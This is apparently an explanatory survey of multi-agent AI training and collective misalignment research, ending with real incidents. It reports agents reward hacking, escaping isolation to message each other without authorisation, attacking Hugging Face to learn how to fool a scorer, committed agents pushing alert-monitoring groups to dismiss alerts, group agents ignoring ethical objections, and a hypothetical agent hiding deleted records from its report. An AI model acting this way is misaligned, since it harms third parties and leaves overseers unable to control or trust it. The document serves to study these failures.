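Many teams have no fixed order of turns, because a lead agent breaks up the task and calls on helpers as needed, perhaps once in one attempt and six times in another. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, train such teams with M-GRPO, which compares the lead agent's attempts with one another and does the same for the helper's.

Separate comparisons matter because the two roles can earn very different rewards. If the helper averages 0.8 and the lead 0.3, a shared average of 0.55 would encourage most of what the helper does and discourage most of what the lead does. Zhang's survey of credit assignment describes Dr. MAS (February 2026), a method that likewise compares each agent's rewards with that agent's own average. The Dr. MAS paper reports stable training where ordinary GRPO for teams broke down.

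In M-GRPO, the lead agent's reward depends on whether its final answer is correct and in a valid format. The helper's reward is a weighted sum of three scores: one for format, one for the lead's final answer, and a language model's rating of how well the helper did its subtask. Suppose the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 (made-up values) and the lead's answer is wrong. The helper made two correctly formatted calls, finding the right web page on one (rated 1) and nothing useful on the other (rated 0.2). The calls earn 0.5 and 0.18. Only the rating differs between them, so the helper's training depends heavily on a language model's judgment, which could be wrong.

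The number of helper calls varies between attempts, so M-GRPO copies or drops records at random until each attempt has eight. Hong and colleagues report that, on three tests that include web research, a team trained with M-GRPO consistently beat both a single agent trained with GRPO and a team in which only the lead agent learned.

A lead agent may also need to learn when to use helpers at all. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of work up to May 2026, describes how the company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 helpers. The lead agent's reward was

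$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The second term rewards working in parallel, which an agent could exploit by starting helpers that do nothing useful. The third makes this harder by rewarding helpers for finishing their work. Moonshot reduced both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end only the task result counted.

### Rewards from the interaction itself

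Li and colleagues also tested a second method, SEPO, in which the Thinker and Solver each score their own work and their partner's. Each agent still gets a reward of about 1 for a correct answer and about −1 for a wrong one, but the scores adjust these rewards slightly so that the agent rated as contributing more gets more of the credit or blame. If the Thinker's share of the combined ratings is 0.7, and its average share on that problem is 0.5, its reward is 1.04 for a correct answer and −1.04 for a wrong one.

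A team that paired Olmo 3 with the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 87.4% on MATH500 when trained with SEPO, about the same as with a shared reward (87.2%). SEPO did better on AMC23 (82.5% against 72.5%) but worse on another maths test (25.4% against 27.9%). Li and colleagues warn that the ratings can be noisy or exploitable. But because the ratings adjust the reward only slightly, agents can't earn a positive reward for a wrong answer by praising each other.

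Other methods rely more on the agents' interaction. According to Zhang's survey of team training, CoMAS derives rewards from the agents' discussions, while SiriuS and *Multiagent Finetuning* train agents on successful or majority-supported exchanges. Majority support is useful when no answer key exists, but if three of four agents share a misconception, training on their agreement will teach it to the fourth. Zhang also warns that agents may write longer messages to get higher scores from a judge, and that a judge from the same model family may drift along with the agents it rates.

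### When team training learns efficiently

Deshmukh and colleagues compared how quickly the methods learned in a simple simulated game, giving each the same number of scored attempts. The table shows normalised regret, which measures how far the teams fell short of the best possible reward during training.

| Team size | Shared reward | C3 | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.244 | 0.125 |
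| 4 | 0.116 | 0.255 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.273 | 0.102 |

For two agents, a shared reward was slightly better than COSAC, and individual credit helped only in larger teams. C3 always came last because it used most of its attempts to test alternatives. This is consistent with its success in maths, because Chen and colleagues gave each method eight final answers there, and C3 saved work by reusing each plan for four of them. The eight answers took 10 messages with C3 and 16 with separate attempts.

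Credit is also harder to measure when a message has little influence on the result. Chen and colleagues scored alternative opening messages twice, using separate sets of continuations, and checked whether the two rankings agreed. The correlation was 0.64 for a team of two but 0.01 for a chain of ten, where the first agent's wording hardly affected the final answer. More continuations would reduce the noise, but there may be little to gain from training the first agent in such a chain.

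Li, Deshmukh, Chen and their colleagues mainly compare ways to train a team, so they leave open whether a team learns more efficiently than a single model. Li and colleagues removed the Thinker after training, which lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 1.4 to 4.6 points. But the remaining Solver had learned to work with a Thinker, so a fair comparison would train one model alone with the same amount of computation.

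Hong and colleagues compared their team with a single trained agent, and the team did better. According to Zhang's survey of credit assignment, another method, SHARP (February 2026), improved on its single-agent baselines by an average of 23.7%. These results suggest that teams can help where a task divides naturally into roles, but they don't establish how much of the gain comes from training the agents together rather than from using more models and computation.

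### What the rewards measure

The methods described in detail here all depend mainly on whether the team completed its task.

| Method | Task | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| CCPO and C3 | Maths | Answer key |
| COSAC | Science questions, programming | Answer key, program tests |
| M-GRPO | Research with web tools | Known answer, format check, a language model's rating of the helper |
| Kimi K2.5 | Work divided among many helpers | Task result, with temporary bonuses for parallel and finished work |

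None of these methods learns a reward from people's judgements of how a team behaves. Zhang's survey of team training sorts rewards into eight families, with sources such as answer checks, successful tool calls, language-model judges and measures of speed. It doesn't list human judgements of team behaviour, but it covers only a selection of papers.

These experiments therefore test whether agents can coordinate to reach a known goal, but not whether a team does what people want when nobody can write that goal down. Suppose two teams fix the same software fault. In one, the coder asks before deleting a customer's old records. In the other, the coder deletes them without asking, and the reviewer leaves this out of the final report. Both teams earn full marks if their programs pass the tests. Zhang also found no paper in the collection that trained teams to accept human intervention during a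 task, or that used reinforcement learning explicitly to teach a team when to stop.

Developers could use most of these credit methods with a reward model trained on human comparisons of whole team transcripts. Chen and colleagues point out that C3 works with any final reward, though a judge's inconsistency would add noise. But assigning credit accurately doesn't correct a flawed reward. If a reward model gives a team 0.6 for an honest report and 0.8 for one that hides the deleted records, the agent that hid them gets a credit of 0.2, and training teaches that agent to hide them again.

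## Experiments on groups of separately aligned models

A developer can also build a group from models trained individually to behave well, for instance by giving copies of one chatbot different roles. Nobody trains them as a team, and safety tests may have covered only a single copy. Researchers call it collective misalignment when the group does things that its members don't do alone or were not meant to do.

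### Agreeing on a word

The simplest experiments use choices with no right answer. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had copies of a language model play a naming game. In each round, two agents each choose one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers only its most recent rounds.

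The researchers tested four models on eleven pairs of words, with 1,000 games per pair in groups of 24. To save computation, they first recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible recent history, then simulated the games from those records.

Groups often strengthened a preference that single agents already had, but they also created and reversed preferences. A single copy of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", while groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", the four models had almost the same individual tendencies, yet groups settled on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two.

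Larger groups were more predictable. A single copy of GPT-4o had no preference between "White" and "African", but as the group grew, the share of games that ended with "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100%. A few chance early matches can decide the game in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where even a slight bias in how agents respond to each other determines the result. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

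### Copying the majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied agents that, unlike those in the naming game, earned no points for agreeing. At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which of two opinions to support. It had no memory and didn't see its own earlier choice. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs, mostly in groups of 50.

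One formula described nearly all the results. If $m$ is the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, the chance that an agent chooses A is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta(m+h)}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Here $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ is their own leaning towards A.

Suppose $\beta=2$ and $h=0.05$ (made-up values). An agent that sees an even split chooses A 55% of the time. The table shows the support for A if every agent in a very large group chooses again in each round.

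| Round | Starting from an even split | Starting from 40% support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 55% | 35% |
| 2 | 65% | 28% |
| 3 | 80% | 17% |
| 4 | 93% | 8% |
| 5 | 97% | 4% |
| Eventually | 98% | 3% |

If each agent chooses A 55% of the time when it sees an even split, a large group that starts evenly split almost always reaches a 98% majority for A. But if only 40% support A at the start, the group settles on B, although every agent leans towards A. The dividing line is initial support of about 45%. If agents chose A more than about 74% of the time when they saw an even split, the group would settle on A from any starting point.

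De Marzo and colleagues found that a group's starting majority could decide its final opinion for some pairs of opinions but not for others. Groups of Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started from an even split. When 90% of a group started with "biological sex classification", almost every group kept it. With renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups always settled on renewable energy. According to the fitted formula, a group could get stuck on the opinion it would normally reject for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

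However, "aligned" here means only that the group reaches the opinion it would reach starting from an even split. A group that normally settles on cats would count as misaligned if it settled on dogs. Copying the majority can also help, because if A is the correct answer to a factual question, the group in the first column is right far more often than its members.

### Committed minorities

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether they could push a group into the opposite opinion by temporarily adding agents whose opinion never changed. Adding 35 of them to 50 ordinary agents made a Gemma group switch sides on the gender question, and the group didn't switch back after they were removed. On the energy question, even 225 had no lasting effect. The researchers say that a minority of under 10% could be enough to switch a group for some pairs of opinions.

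In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) studied a more practical task. Twelve copies of a small Llama model monitored security alerts and decided whether to pass each one to a human or dismiss it. The prompt rewarded agents for matching their partners. The researchers then replaced some agents with ones that always dismissed alerts.

The remaining agents dismissed more alerts as the number of committed agents grew. Magistrali and Shani predicted the average dismissal rate from the group's behaviour before the attack, and their predictions for three minority sizes were accurate to within one percentage point. After Magistrali and Shani removed or replaced the committed agents, the average dismissal rate returned to near its original level, even when the pressure had lasted 30 rounds.

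The two studies probably differ because these monitors followed one another less strongly. In the worked example, one extra point of support for A near an even split becomes about two points in the next round, so a small shift grows. In Magistrali and Shani's fitted curve, one extra point becomes at most 0.9 points, so a shift fades once its cause is gone. Their estimate is uncertain, however, and the true figure could be above 1.

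Even without an attack, groups behaved differently from single agents. A single agent dismissed two borderline alerts at similar rates, 39% for the first and 34% for the second. In a group, agents dismissed the second alert more often than the first, by 28 percentage points. Letting agents read each other's reasons removed most of this difference. In one test, sharing reasons also weakened the committed agents' influence, but in another it made the group dismiss more alerts even when nobody was attacking.

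### Alignment by instruction

These experiments used each model as its developer had trained it. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), which reports 1,584 simulations in 16 languages, varied alignment through the prompt rather than through training. In the first study, Fukui varied how many of the ten agents in each group were told to behave in an aligned way, and scored each group on an index of harmful group behaviour.

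Having more instructed agents in a group reduced harmful behaviour by about 1.8 standard deviations in English but increased it by about 0.8 in Japanese. The instructions helped in eight of the 16 languages and had no effect or did harm in the other eight. Telling agents to think for themselves didn't help, and those agents became the main source of the harmful behaviour. In a final study of three models, the benefit in English appeared in all three, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model.

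Given these results, a developer can't assume a safety instruction tested in English will work in a group of agents that use another language. The results don't show how RLHF affects groups, because an instruction doesn't change the model's weights.

### One model, alone and as an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a standard closer to what developers mean by alignment. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, gave the same tasks to a single copy of Claude and to a group of copies with different roles. They judged business proposals partly by Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic publishes for its models.

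In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. These tasks were based on cases in which US regulators had penalised companies. In one of them, the consultancy had to propose how a regional bank could increase its profits, which a real lender had done through discrimination. In the other two tasks, a software team had to recommend news articles or decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The cheapest or most popular solution to each of these two was harmful.

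With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents' proposals scored an average of 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. This was partly because single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from groups also found the groups' proposals less ethical.

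Dividing up the work was one cause, because agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics of the whole plan. When other agents objected, their colleagues often ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In the news task, single agents usually added rules to filter out misinformation, but groups almost never did. One group member had written a fairly balanced ranking program but still approved a colleague's plan that favoured misinformation.

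Using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely removed the problem in two of the three settings. The table shows how far the groups' ethics scores fell below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 was more ethical than the other model by the same amount alone and in groups, so the gap between acting alone and acting in a group remained. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which part of the training helped. The researchers found no consistent gap for two GPT models. One scored poorly on ethics even alone, and the other had trouble following the format for sending emails.

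### Changing the alignment method

Training one model in several ways shows more clearly what training contributes. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*. Each trained version joined groups of GPT-4o-mini copies. Its job was to get the other members to reconsider their reasoning rather than to give them the answer.

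In one task, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the group must test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. If the visible sides are D, A, 4 and 7, the right answer is to turn over A and 7.

Most of the training data came from GPT-4o, which simulated group discussions and rated possible comments by how much they helped. The researchers then ran 50 conversations with each version, first with ordinary groups and then with groups whose members were told to acknowledge its comments but not act on them. The table shows how often the group reached a fully correct answer.

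| How the model was trained | Ordinary group | Group told not to act on comments |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating good comments | 35.5% | 28.3% |
| Imitating good discussions | 36.9% | 47.4% |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 38.2% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related method | 35.2% | 39.1% |
| FAAF, designed for group discussion | 48.5% | 52.6% |

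The choice of method clearly affected the results. FAAF, which trains the model to pay attention to what the group disagrees about, did best in both kinds of group. The same three researchers had helped to develop it. In a second task, working out the weights of blocks, groups with the DPO model agreed on slightly more facts than groups with the FAAF model. However, about 17% of the DPO groups' shared beliefs were wrong, compared with 7% for the FAAF groups.

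Nath and colleagues explain this with a theorem showing that DPO and IPO find the best policy only if the other agents take the model's comments as intended. Suppose the model correctly suggests turning over the odd number but doesn't mention the even one. A colleague may then wrongly turn over the 4 as well as the A and the 7.

The experiment only partly supports this explanation. If altered or ignored advice were the main problem, groups told not to act on comments should have done worse. They did do worse with all six versions on a measure that gives partial credit, though sometimes only slightly, but with four of the six they were fully correct more often. Also, the study measured whether groups solved puzzles, not whether they behaved ethically.

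### Competing for an audience

Training can also change what a model claims. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, with about 8 billion parameters each, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, election campaign messages and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who commented on both messages and chose between them. The model then trained on the message that the majority preferred, and in one version it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The trained model's messages then competed with the original model's.

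The trained models usually won slightly more often. The version that learned from comments made its largest gain on Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5% of the time. Human participants also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 56% of 925 choices. But harmful content mostly increased, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. The table shows how often GPT-4o found each kind of harmful content before and after this training.

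| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist language in campaigns | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78.

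El and Zou conclude that models become less aligned as they become more competitive. Rates of harmful behavior rose in nine of ten cases, but most started low, so a 189% rise in disinformation meant about three more posts in every hundred. Success and harm also didn't always increase together. Llama's posts became more popular but contained less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales.

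It is also unclear how much of the harm came from competition. An audience choosing between two messages from the same model resembles a labeller comparing two responses in ordinary RLHF, which can also reward misleading answers. To isolate the effect of competition, the researchers would have needed to train another copy on the same audience's approval without a rival message. In a real market, competition gives companies a reason to keep using a harmful model, since a company that stops may lose customers to one that doesn't.

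### Private agreements

Agents could also misbehave by cooperating too well. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nakamura and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared goal and a way to talk privately. Nobody told the agents to collude, but private conversations could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, which made the group perform worse.

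However, collusive talk didn't always lead to collusive action, so an audit that only counted suspicious messages would exaggerate the problem. Auditors also need to check what the agents did, and should ask who was harmed, as buyers were by high prices in the pricing game.

### Does alignment compose?

Several of these researchers argue that alignment doesn't "compose", meaning that a group of aligned models isn't necessarily aligned. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) was an early call to treat alignment as a dynamic and social process. Shen and colleagues say that because alignment doesn't compose by default, groups need their own safety tests. Großmann adds that if aligned models can form a misaligned group, then an aligned group may also do harm once it deals with people and institutions, and developers would have to establish alignment again at every level.

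One objection is that the experiments measure different things.

| Study | What counted as good behaviour |
|---|---|
| Flint and colleagues | Keeping a single agent's preference between two words |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Reaching the opinion that the group reaches from an even split |
| Magistrali and Shani | Judging alerts as agents do without an attack |
| Fukui | A low score on an index of harmful group behaviour |
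| Shen and colleagues | Following Claude's published principles, or avoiding harm in the software tasks |
| Nath and colleagues | Solving the puzzle |
| El and Zou | Avoiding misleading or harmful content |

Only some of these experiments have much to do with human values. A group's switch from one harmless word to another is weak evidence that a group of safe models will do something dangerous.

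Another objection, which Großmann accepts, is that nobody showed the agents were fully aligned to begin with. A fully aligned agent would presumably keep to its principles when another agent ignored its objections. The apparent group failure may therefore be an ordinary failure of the model in a situation its training didn't cover.

If so, better tests of single models might be enough. A developer could show one agent made-up messages from colleagues and see how it responds. Magistrali and Shani tried a similar test. It worked well when an explicit rule settled the matter. For one borderline alert, however, predictions from a single agent with invented histories overestimated the group's dismissal rate by 18 percentage points. Predictions based on records of real interaction were much more accurate.

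Some groups also correct their members' errors. Discussion raised accuracy in Carro and colleagues' panels of different models, but not in panels of copies of the same model. In the card task, groups with any of the six trained models ended with more accurate answers than their members' initial ones. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that a group can be reliable even if its members aren't, provided that it limits what each one can see. In its test, a system with separate agents for checking and evaluation faced an impossible research task. The system first tried to fabricate an answer, but over five rounds it moved towards refusing and suggesting alternatives. This is only one example, but it shows that a group's structure can improve its behaviour as well as worsen it.

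The experiments therefore support only the modest claim that good behaviour in tests of a single model doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a group. The results with Opus 4.1 are the best evidence for this, because the same model did the same tasks alone and in a group, and was judged by a standard its developer had published. The experiments don't show that groups are generally worse, or that fully aligned agents working for the same user would fail together. A stronger claim holds in theory when agents have different owners, because in the pricing game each agent serves its owner perfectly and both owners still end up worse off than they could be.

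None of these experiments shows how the choice of alignment method affects whether a model's ethical behaviour carries over to groups. Nath and colleagues varied the alignment method but measured puzzle-solving. Shen and colleagues measured ethics, but they compared finished products. A researcher could combine the two designs by training one model with several alignment methods and giving each version the same ethical tasks, first alone and then in a group of copies.

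## Agents interacting in the real world

In the pricing game, two agents can serve their owners perfectly and still keep prices high for everybody else. Software that sets petrol prices automatically may have had a similar effect in Germany, where it became widely available in 2017.

### Petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the software affected margins, the difference between a station's retail price and the wholesale price. They didn't know which stations used it, so they looked for stations that abruptly changed their pricing habits, such as how often they adjusted prices. About 30% of stations changed on several such measures within four weeks, most of them in mid-2017.

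Comparing these stations with the rest could mislead, because an owner may buy the software when the local market is already changing. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations, and based their estimates on the predicted adoption. A headquarters decides for many stations, so conditions around any one station should affect its decision less.

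Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software had mainly helped stations predict demand, those without competitors should have gained too. The most telling comparison, from a 2020 version of the study by Assad and colleagues, is in areas with just two stations, where margins didn't change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. On a margin of 8 cents per litre, that would be about 2 cents more.

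We would expect this pattern if the programs had learned not to undercut each other, as in the repeated pricing game. However, the researchers observed prices, not the programs' strategies, and they had to infer who used the software. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition".

If they are right, each program served its owner well at the expense of drivers, who were in the same position as the buyers in the pricing game.

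### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of multi-agent systems into three types.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two robots carrying a table choose different doors |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | The flatmates' assistants can't agree on a budget |
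| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people don't want them to, such as in a market | Two shops' agents keep prices high |

The petrol case fits collusion in this broad sense. In law, collusion usually requires an agreement, which the study didn't establish.

The type of failure matters because a remedy for one type can make another worse. Letting agents communicate would help the robots choose a door, but it could also help the shops' agents keep prices high.

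### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a flag to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but many of them found a way to leave messages on a shared internal system.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

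Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not give them the flag. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues there.

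This account of the motive differs from OpenAI's, which describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Under either account, this was ordinary reward hacking on an unusual scale. The two motives also overlap to some extent. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the findings that learning about the scorer was the most common reason agents gave for joining, while others joined for solutions or shared access to computers.

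Working as a group made the agents more effective. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed some of that work on. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but might help the rest. For example, an agent could set up a program that reported on the scorer after the agent had finished, which would have been no use to an agent working alone.

Participation also spread quickly. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% joined. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group, and they tended to help other agents in general. But their decisions weren't independent, since they read the same messages and nearly all ran on the same model.

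The incident is closest to collusion, because the agents cooperated when their developer wanted them kept apart. The agents also miscoordinated. One gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a plan, and another accidentally posted under a different agent's name. Some agents later began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had written them.

### How training contributed

OpenAI's report traces part of this behaviour to reinforcement learning. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the cheating. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning agents wrote during training and found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the main model.

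Agents had also learned to contact one another without permission. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work using an official collaboration tool, and believes some of them generalised from this to leaving notes in shared systems. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but there was a sharp rise in serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have.

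The incident is weak evidence that well-aligned agents become misaligned when they meet, because the main model had learned to cheat and to look for other agents before the test began. But it does show that a group can turn such habits into much greater harm than most of its members would probably have managed alone.

OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made the models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

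OpenAI now plans to use what it calls alignment reward models throughout reinforcement learning to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. It also plans more training on interactions between agents. In an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader worried that harmful coordination might not be obvious from any single transcript. A request to test a file, for example, can look harmless to someone who hasn't seen the plan it belongs to. A reward model that scores one agent's transcript at a time may therefore miss such coordination.

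The evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone, because its agreement with METR excluded the question of how the behaviour arose. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR found that Sol's analyses often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

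### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit, opened to AI agents in January 2026. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity. People could connect an agent and let it post on its own, but they could also tell it what to write.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. The software behind most agents woke them at regular intervals, usually every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person stepped in. Li measured irregularity by the coefficient of variation:

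$$\text{CoV}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 14 hours have the same average but give about 1.4. Li could classify the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Mostly autonomous | 15.3% |
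| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Influenced by people | 54.8% |

Li also traced six of the topics that had attracted attention and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts that posted in close coordination had written 32% of all comments. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each.

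These percentages are rough estimates, because an unreliable server can make an autonomous agent post irregularly and a person can dictate posts that go out on a regular schedule. Li found no association between timing and either promotional language or the characteristics of the owners' accounts. Li argues that these measures capture different kinds of human influence, but the lack of association also means that there is little independent evidence for the timing measure.

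The best support comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. About 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, far above the share of such accounts overall. This suggests that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but not that the owners chose what the agents posted.

Researchers disagree about how much people steered Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site's interactions as involving no human users, while *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public records aren't enough to determine how much of the activity was prompted by humans.

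The agents interacted less than the volume of posts suggests. In Li's data, about 94% of comments replied directly to a post instead of continuing a conversation, and agents rarely returned one another's comments. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, also found little real dialogue, but the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. Laboratory groups of language models conform in similar ways, though on Moltbook some of the conformity may have come from the agents' owners.

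None of the three types of failure fits Moltbook well. The agents had no common task, and the accounts that posted in coordination may have belonged to one person.

### Why these cases can't isolate the reward

None of the three cases separates the effect of a learned reward from the effects of other factors. The petrol study estimates the effect of adopting pricing software, whatever its objective, and there is no sign that anyone trained the software on human comparisons. Moltbook's agents differed in their models, owners and personality instructions. In the Hugging Face incident, most agents shared a model, but there was no otherwise identical model trained with a different reward to compare it with.

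A developer could isolate a reward's effect by training one copy of a model with it and one without, then testing both alone and in groups under the same conditions. Suppose the reward raises the rate of unauthorised actions from 1% to 3% when agents work alone, and from 2% to 12% when they work in groups (made-up figures). The reward then adds 2 percentage points alone and 10 in groups, so 8 points of its effect in groups depend on the agents' interaction.

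The developer would have to repeat the test with many separate groups. Agents that share a message board influence one another, so 1,200 agents on one board count as one trial, not 1,200 independent ones.

For outsiders to check such a test, or to learn more from real incidents, developers would have to publish several kinds of records:

- **Rewards:** what each reward measured, how much weight it had and when that changed, and whether it came from a reward model, written criteria or a check. For a reward model, outsiders would also need the labelling instructions, and to know whether labellers saw whole interactions or one agent's part.
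- **Model versions:** copies from before and after each change to the reward, or secure access to them, so that outsiders can run the same test on both.
- **Interactions:** which agents could communicate, what they sent, and which instructions, tools and safeguards they had.
- **Human involvement:** when a person prompted, corrected or stopped an agent.
- **Uneventful runs:** how often similar groups worked without incident.

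Some of these records contain private data or details useful to attackers, so developers might have to show them to independent investigators instead of publishing them in full. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has made a similar proposal, under which companies would log incidents systematically and investigate how training and deployment produced the motives behind the most serious ones. OpenAI has published graphs of how misbehaviour changed during part of one training run. They show when it increased, but not how much of the increase the reward caused, which would require a second run under a different reward.
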